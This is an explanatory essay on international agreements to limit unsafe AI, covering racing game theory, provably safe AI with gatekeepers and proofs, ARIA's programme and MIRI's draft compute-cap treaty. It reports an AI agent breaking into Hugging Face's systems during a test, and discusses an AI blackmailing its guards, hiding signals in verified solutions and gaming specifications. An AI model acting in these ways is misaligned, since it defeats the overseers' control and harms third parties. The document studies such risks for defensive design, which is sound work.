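# International agreements to limit unsafe AI development: provably safe design, arms control precedents and diplomacy

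## Why one developer's precautions do not protect everyone

In international agreements on AI safety, states commit to limit how they, or the companies under their laws, build the most powerful AI. The case for these agreements starts from the fact that a developer that tests its models carefully, or stops training new ones, makes only its own models safer. A less careful rival can carry on as before, and may take the lead as a result. Anyone designing a safety measure therefore has to account for non-adopters, the developers and states that build AI without the safeguards others use.

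At the end of 2026, Anthropic, a leading American developer, put off training its next model by six weeks, to January (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*). It also asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. The delay binds only Anthropic, and an American law would also bind its American competitors, but a laboratory in Beijing could ignore both.

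### What the developers are building

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, analyse data and hold a conversation, whereas older systems did a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes how developers make these models. A model is a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Nobody programs the model's skills by hand, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly.

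Initial training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days at full use. Compute interests diplomats because chips and data centres are physical, so inspectors can count them and governments can refuse to export them, while ideas are much harder to count or block.

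A finished model is a file. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Even when a developer keeps the weights private, others can reproduce some of the model's capability through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it helps other developers catch up cheaply.

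AI was advancing quickly by late 2026. *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review (Benaich, 2026), describes AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) doing valuable work in software and science, and AI helping to build AI. Within months, AI systems reached the ceiling of mathematics, science and coding tests that were supposed to last for years, according to *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026*, a summary of the review from the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer. Chinese companies are trying to catch up, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

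Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, and nobody is certain that it can. The word gained a second meaning in September 2026, when President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the government's name for the whole technology. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that not all agencies have adopted the new name. The difference in meaning matters for treaties because a ban on superintelligence in the newer sense would outlaw today's chatbots, which the older sense does not cover.

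### Two harms that travel

The more familiar danger is misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to break into computer systems or get help with a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, Bengio and colleagues report. But an attacker needs only one model that will help. If four developers refuse dangerous requests and a fifth publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the attacker will use the fifth, and the victims may live in a country that has never hosted an AI company. Careful developers still help by leaving attackers fewer sources and giving defenders more time, but they cannot determine by themselves how well people are protected.

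Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction, or copy itself to machines they do not own. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Smaller failures have occurred since. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent undergoing an internal cybersecurity test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026), California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including this one. The break-in was far less serious than a system nobody can stop, but it shows how a developer's test can harm a company that had no say in the precautions.

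*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls uncontrolled superintelligence, the extreme case, a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and its rivals alike. Governments accepted a milder version of this point at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Their declaration, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Each government still has to decide what to do while unsure what the others will do.

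### Two states, one choice

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can model this problem. Suppose two states, A and B, can each either restrain their AI development or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, with higher numbers better. B's values are the same with the roles reversed. The result depends on one entry, the value of racing while the other side holds back.

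| What happens | Payoff to A if racing alone pays 5 | Payoff to A if racing alone pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| A races, B restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A restrains, B races | 1 | 1 |

In the column where racing alone yields 5, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining if it expects B to restrain. If it expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A races because it gains one point by doing so whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would keep its word, A would do better by breaking its own.

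If racing alone is instead worth 3, A still prefers to race when B races, 2 against 1, but prefers to hold back when B holds back, 4 against 3. There are two stable outcomes, both holding back or both racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. In the story, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to go after one himself.

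Suppose A thinks B will show restraint with probability p in the stag hunt. A's expected value is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice for A when p is above one half. The exact threshold depends on the made-up numbers, but any stag hunt requires some minimum confidence that the other side will show restraint.

People easily overlook the outcome in which both sides hold back. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Debates about AI have a similar gap when people treat a pause by one country as the only kind. The American Enterprise Institute,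 a think tank, has objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it is not an objection to a mutual pause.

### Which game is it?

People who favour racing usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, and so do some who deplore it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which is in the second group, treats the lack of a third party to enforce a bargain as the main obstacle. The high value of racing while others hold back rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner could dominate everyone else. If advanced AI confers such an advantage, a developer has a great deal to gain from coming first and faces disaster if it comes second.

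Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that number on two grounds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They doubt that the winner would gain the expected advantage, since rivals can steal or distil its models, or sabotage its data centres, before its lead becomes decisive. They also argue that haste raises dangers the winner cannot escape, from AI takeover to a preventive war launched by a frightened rival. Their payoff table begins as a prisoner's dilemma, and they then lower the value of racing alone until it only equals that of mutual restraint. They note that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Their argument is weakest against a rival that is certain to race. They take no position on that case, but argue that no real rival is certain to race and that a state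 which starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow.

Suppose that the 5 in the example is the value of a *safe* solo victory, and that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues assume. If the other entries stay the same, the average payoff of racing alone is 0.85 × 5 plus 0.15 times the value of catastrophe. This payoff drops below 4, turning the dilemma into a stag hunt, once the value of catastrophe is below about −1.7. It reaches 3 when that value is about −8.3. A government that takes human extinction seriously would set the value far lower, while one that thinks the real chance is closer to 0.1% would probably still treat the payoff of racing alone as 5. The 15% is a judgement drawn from surveys of researchers, not a measurement, so two governments could look at the same evidence and believe they are in different games.

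Real states are also unequal, which the table does not show. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard, and describe a situation they call "subversion", in which the frontrunner fears catastrophe enough to pause, but the laggard fears it less and sees the pause as a chance to overtake. One developer's caution protects others least in this situation. When the two sides are almost level, they tend to race in the model, because a small cut in safety can decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause can be in both states' interest if the perceived cost of losing control rises far enough, but they concede that the room for one currently looks limited.

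### What an agreement would have to achieve

In a stag hunt both sides already want the same outcome, so an agreement has to supply reassurance. Anything that shows each state what the other is doing will help, and a modest exchange of information might be enough. It also helps to make misplaced trust less harmful, because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the problem more than anything else. In the example, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the confidence a state needs from one half to one third, while cutting the payoff to 0 raises the requirement to two thirds. If this is the right game, the main thing to work on would be the distrust between Washington and Beijing, which analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* call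 a danger to all of humanity.

Reassurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side still gains by cheating. The agreement has to change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, and the other side then resumes its own work in time, so that the cheat ends up with 2 instead of 5. The average payoff from cheating is then 5 − 3d, compared with 4 for honesty, so honesty is the better choice if inspectors catch more than one cheat in three. But if they discover the cheating only after the lead has become decisive, the cheat still gets 5, and even perfect detection does not deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to respond shrinks during a pause.

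Repetition normally makes the dilemma less severe, because a state that cheats loses the other's future cooperation. Jervis relies on this for ordinary rivalry between states, but it may fail for AI if winning once ends the competition. Even a stag hunt is less stable between states than between hunters, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

Rivals have bargained under such conditions before, through arms control. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic definition in 1961. In the passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they observe that the relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war neither chose, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control is cooperation between rivals for those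 ends, and it does not require friendship or even fewer weapons. Their contemporary Donald Brennan added a test, that the controls should remove more danger than they introduce.

Such bargains depend on verification, which has two meanings in this field. In computer science, formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Testing a sorting program covers only the lists somebody tried, while a proof covers every possible list, provided that the processor works as described. In diplomacy, treaty verification means collecting and assessing evidence of whether parties keep their commitments, for instance by counting chips and auditing data centres. Even with a flawless proof about a model in California, inspectors would know nothing more about an undeclared data centre elsewhere. They could also correctly confirm that a state is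 keeping to a limit that was set too high to be safe.

Proposals for dealing with non-adopters fall into four groups. Some computer scientists want to build AI that comes with a checkable proof of safety, so that people can rely on the design instead of the developer's good intentions. Advocates of a treaty want states to cap or halt dangerous development together, with inspectors to check compliance. Others want the more careful states to keep a technological lead and deter rivals from reckless projects. Gradualists would begin with modest steps such as hotlines and shared testing, and leave binding limits until governments have more reason to trust one another.

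## The case for AI that can be proved safe

Developers check new models mostly by testing them. They ask people to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, then correct the failures those people find and release it. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, and users still got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to become safer, as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

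A year earlier, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a bolder version of the case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They assume that an AI much cleverer than people will find flaws that testers missed and could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people guarding it. But even such an AI cannot prove a false theorem. They would therefore let a powerful AI act only when it supplies a proof that the action meets a safety requirement, so that people could rely on the proof without trusting the AI.

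### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant system" for anything that provably meets a formal specification. For software, they build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. If the proof fails, the program does not run, regardless of who wrote it or why.

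Producing such a program takes four steps: discovering a method that does the job, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. Machine learning is already good at discovering methods, but it leaves them buried in a network's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to take over the coding and the proving as well. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and no AI would write the program that checks the proofs.

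Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the finished systems will generally not be neural networks, though they admit this is controversial. They consider the inside of a language model too messy to verify. They think a network's advantage is in learning, and that ordinary software could do what it has learned just as efficiently. An AI might write that software directly, much as a physicist writes down a law of motion instead of relying on a feel for how balls fly. Or a second AI could study the first one's network and extract the algorithm, which is one aim of mechanistic interpretability. They concede that the direct route may need an AI already at the level of AGI, which some researchers think would be too late.

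Provably compliant hardware extends the idea to chips and machines. A compliant processor would not run a program without a valid proof, and a compliant plane would not fly into a building. Secure circuits would check each request before carrying it out, so a user could not break the rule and risk a fine. If sensors detected signs of tampering, such as a change in temperature or an electric field, the device's cryptographic keys would be erased. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They want governments to require the check in all sufficiently powerful hardware, because a developer with unrestricted chips could ignore the scheme.

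The case for provably safe AI depends on proofs being easy to check. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a checker goes down the list confirming that each one does. Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of candidate lists grows exponentially with their length. Factoring is similar. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a program that checks proofs in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, in time proportional to the length of the proof. The program has 300 lines of code, which is short enough for a careful person to read.

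Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If a proof of length 2n has 2^(2n) candidates, two halves of length n have only 2^n + 2^n in total. With n = 20, that is about 2 million candidates instead of about a trillion. Splitting the proof requires guessing a useful halfway point, which Tegmark and Omohundro think language models will be good at.

They also argue that proof is the only path to a guarantee. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable hostile AI may find. The argument is strong for a program on an idealised computer, since the axioms can describe every state the computer can enter. It is weaker for a machine in the physical world, because where the axioms leave something open, the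 violation may occur only in an imaginary world that fits the axioms but differs from ours. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The lack of a proof is therefore grounds for suspicion, but it does not show that a system is dangerous.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the idea into a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. A neural network produces an output, and a separate system, often called a gatekeeper, controls whether that output may affect the world, so nobody has to replace the network or even understand it.

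The gatekeeper needs a world model, a mathematical description of what each output would cause. The model can include uncertainty as probabilities or, where these are unknown, as a range of possibilities. The gatekeeper also needs a safety specification, which states in the terms of the world model which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

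Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales, the longest of which is for verifiers. For world models, level 0 means having no model, level 1 is a simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited. At level 5, no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications go from level 0 to level 7, with hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3 and a complete account of everything people might want in every context at level 7.

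| Level | What the verifier supplies |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Ad hoc tests, then standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
| 4–5 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses, then also to its internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever, then one that starts where failures seem likeliest |
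| 8 | The same, with a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people only have to understand the short program that checks the proof. But a high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a flawless proof about a poor simulator does not strongly guarantee that the AI will be safe in the real world.

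Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that one specification could serve many AI systems, so each new check would take less work and developers would have less reason to skip it. They add that rivals who distrust each other could examine the same proof, and they compare this to the checks that made several nuclear treaties possible.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses

DNA synthesis is a common example in this field. A synthesiser builds strands of DNA to order from four chemical building blocks. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, terrorists use an AI to design a virus and then hire a laboratory to make it.

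Suppose experts compile a list of forbidden fragments, each 50 letters long, from known pathogens. The specification is that the machine must never build a strand containing any of them. Before filling each order, the control program checks every 50-letter stretch of the requested sequence and refuses the order if any stretch is on the list.

Testers could never try every order, since there are about 10^30 (4^50) sequences of 50 letters alone. A proof can cover them all by induction. After checking the first window, the program has either refused the order or found that window clean. If every window up to some position is clean, the next step either refuses the order or extends the clean stretch by one letter. So if the program reaches the end without refusing, no window matches the list. Once a checker has confirmed this reasoning for the actual code, the theorem holds for sequences of any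 length.

The theorem is about a program and a list, so several more assumptions have to hold before anyone can conclude that the machine will not help make a pathogen. The list has to be complete, and it will not include a virus that nobody has catalogued. Different three-letter groups can code for the same building block of a protein, so an attacker might respell a gene without changing the protein it makes. Someone could also order pieces shorter than 50 letters and join them later. The processor has to execute the code correctly, the pumps have to release the letters the program specifies, and nobody may bypass the controller.

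A better specification closes some of these gaps. Omohundro has said that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of permitted sequences from a biosafety board, with the machine refusing everything else. This would block unknown viruses and respelled genes, but scientists would also have to wait for the board's approval before making a new sequence.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, suggests a check based on biology in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A virus has to get into a human cell to infect it, so a verifier could compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires simulating a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. The check would wrongly reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies, but it would be safe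 as long as it never passed a virus that can get in. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and some things that cannot. For example, an estimate that a temperature is below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it is correct if the true figure is 43.

The theorem in this case has the form "if the membrane model allows for everything that can happen, this virus will not enter a human cell". A proof checker can confirm that whole statement, but biologists have to establish that the model does allow for everything, through experiments whose results could be misleading. Proving a theorem of this kind therefore does not prove what will happen in the world.

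Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the world model carries over into a proof's conclusion. If a flawless proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

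### Russell's "provably beneficial" machines

The synthesiser follows a rule that somebody can write down. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has concentrated on the harder case of human preferences, which nobody can specify in full. He hopes to build AI that is "provably beneficial" to people even though it starts out unsure of what they want.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe one way to do this, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine play a game in which both are scored on how well they satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. The machine therefore does best by watching the person, asking questions and accepting correction.

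For example, suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and the owner vetoes the plan when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine asks because it is uncertain, and it would gain nothing by asking if it were sure that the plan was good.

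A gatekeeper's proof shows that certain outcomes will not happen, while Russell's would show that the machine serves people's interests, whatever those turn out to be. But Russell's proof relies on a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If the owner in the example gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10e, which is less than the value of acting at once when e is above 40%. A machine that wrongly estimated its owner's error rate to be above 40% would therefore act without asking. Learning people's preferences from their choices is also difficult, because even unlimited data usually fits more than one set of preferences, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

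### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Most critics accept that formal verification works for software. Andrew Dickson, in an essay that Ammann quotes and answers, objects to extending it to physical systems. When the Perseverance rover went to Mars, its engineers had a guarantee that the lander's onboard software would run as designed. They had no proof that the lander would land, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the software on the way down. Dickson thinks guarantees about the physical world will only ever apply to simplified models of it, probably over short periods. He also doubts that anyone can measure the starting state of something like a human body in enough detail.

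Ammann replies that a model which only has to keep a quantity within bounds does not need complete measurements. To address the problem of short periods, she suggests running an advanced controller alongside a simple, cautious one. The verifier then has to show only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety a couple of steps from now. If it cannot show this, the cautious controller takes over at once. A monitor also compares events with the model's predictions and triggers the same switch when they diverge. This seems a good answer for a power grid, where the backup can still correct the system. It helps less with a synthesiser, because the backup cannot recall a pathogen after it has left the building.

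Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing tool with around a million users, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the framework has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He says that verifying that DNA is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A list of permitted sequences avoids that difficulty because the board makes the biological judgments.

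Ammann and her co-authors reply more generally that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes its assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a written assumption about membrane proteins, but would struggle to find the same assumption inside a trained network. Still, their reply is an argument for careful engineering, while Tegmark and Omohundro had offered something closer to certainty.

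The two sides hardly disagree about verifying the weights of large models. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a model with even a few billion parameters is far too big for existing verification tools, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact do not apply to the real machine. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace the network anyway, and a gatekeeper can check a network's outputs without examining its weights. Hatfield-Dodds has a stronger point about AI that only answers questions. A user can ask it for the best next action, carry that action out automatically and repeat, which turns the tool into an agent. A gatekeeper could check every action in this loop, but only if the user were required to use one.

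An AI might also hide information in a solution that passes every check. If 1,024 designs all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, perhaps as a signal to another AI. Ammann would ask for a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its response would carry at most one bit. Many engineering problems have more than one solution, and for those she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

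Specifications can fail even when the world model is good. Human engineers who follow design rules build sound bridges partly because they want the bridges to stand. An AI that searched for the cheapest design satisfying every rule might find one the rule-makers never imagined, and the bridge might collapse. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a powerful optimiser is used to satisfy it.

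Ammann accepts tighter limits than the 2023 proposal did. She does not think the framework is promising for chatbots, because safe conversation is too open-ended to specify, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. She also restricts it to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by pure computation. Tegmark and Omohundro had said their guarantee would hold "no matter how superintelligent" the AI was. But an AI that knew physics its makers did not might act in ways the world model left out, and a proof based on that model would not cover those actions.

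Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which are also relevant to treaty verification. In 2026, while running the British programme that funds this work, she still listed the problem as an open challenge.

### Machines that write the proofs

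*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In late 2025, its first director, David Dalrymple, abandoned one part of the programme, a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the task. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without his help.

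Ammann succeeded him and revised the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now considers that hypothesis "falsified".

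The programme, which ends in 2027, is focusing first on cybersecurity. Dickson's objection is weaker there because programs interact mostly with other programs. In an earlier project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for the proofs rose steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can write such proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, from the code on Android devices to systems that contain AI agents.

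ARIA's researchers are still working on physical systems, for which they look for compact certificates. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that is never negative and keeps falling until the system comes to rest, as energy does in a pendulum with friction. With such a function, an engineer can show, without calculating every path the system might take, that it will settle down. An AI can do the hard part, finding the function, and a small trusted program can check it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work at the University of Birmingham on supermartingales, which play a similar role when chance is involved.

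Finding proofs has become much less of an obstacle. A team at Meta used AI to prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems in 2022, and Ammann, replying to the critics, cites a rise in scores from 26% to 63% in one year on a standard set of formal mathematics problems. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research mathematics. Automated proving had taken off, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped in 2023 that it soon would.

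This does not settle other parts of their plan. A mathematician who gives an AI a conjecture already has an exact statement to prove, and its axioms need not match anything physical. For a synthesiser or a power grid, somebody must first write the statement and the axioms. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving sooner than with writing these. AI assistants can suggest models and look for counterexamples, but people still have to judge whether a specification matches what they intended. Dalrymple notes that it is much harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. However, an AI can still give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more proofs, and ARIA is funding tools to help people write and audit them.

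Security specialists see a place for proof among other protections. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, whose answers put a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI first in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. The verification they had in mind would rule out specific actions, such as a model's unauthorised transfer out of a company's computers. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, is more ambitious. It wants guarantees that remain meaningful for superintelligence, and plans to work out which guarantees are impossible under stated assumptions.

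## The case for a treaty that caps or halts dangerous development

Even if RESI and ARIA publish every tool they build, a developer in a hurry can decline to use them. Treaty advocates want to bind the developers themselves, and they argue that every state able to host a dangerous project must accept the same limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has written a full draft of such a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. Their draft would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence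 everywhere, potentially for decades.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares continuing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. They would rather halt development than license it because they think regulators, like everyone else, do not know how to make a superintelligence safe. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants over risks hundreds of times less likely.

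An early halt would also be easier to enforce. As long as no existing model is dangerous, inspectors only have to stop people from training new ones. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to monitor inference, the running of finished models, which is more intrusive. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. But by late 2026 AI was helping to build AI, as Benaich describes, so a treaty signed now would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models too.

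### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft sets three limits on training compute and one on chips. It measures chips against the H100, an AI processor made by Nvidia.

| Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | The developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run |
| 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Banned |
| 10^24 FLOP in a training run | Banned |
| Computing power or memory of 16 H100s in one connected cluster | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

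Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose capping training compute instead. They set the cap low to leave a margin for error. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap. The hundred-day run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example would use 900 times as much compute as the cap allows, so for companies at the frontier the cap would amount to a halt.

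People could keep using existing models, but the draft would limit post-training, which is further training of a finished model. The draft counts any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. The limit is meant to stop people from making large modifications to open-weight models.

Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data. The code could use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, even above the cap.

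The chip limit follows from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic pace, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore run small experiments but would find a banned run impractical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously.

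States would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. A large data centre could stay where it is, under private ownership, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, though Scher and colleagues expect clusters this small to be hard to find.

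Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Normally, members could buy these chips and sellers would have to refuse anyone else, which would give countries a reason to join. The treaty's governing council could cap yearly production to stop any member from stockpiling chips for a breakout, an attempt to gain a decisive lead before others can respond.

### Why the draft restricts research as well

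A cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which would make it 100 times lower in a little over four years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take 10^22, which 16 unmonitored chips could supply in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

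The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. States could not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's staff classed as prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

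To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, which makes this more feasible. But a few people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers could go undetected, and Scher calls research restrictions one of the plan's weak points.

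### Two governments with vetoes

The United States and China would form the Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The council would set policy and the budget, and could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update technical definitions. Its director-general could change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

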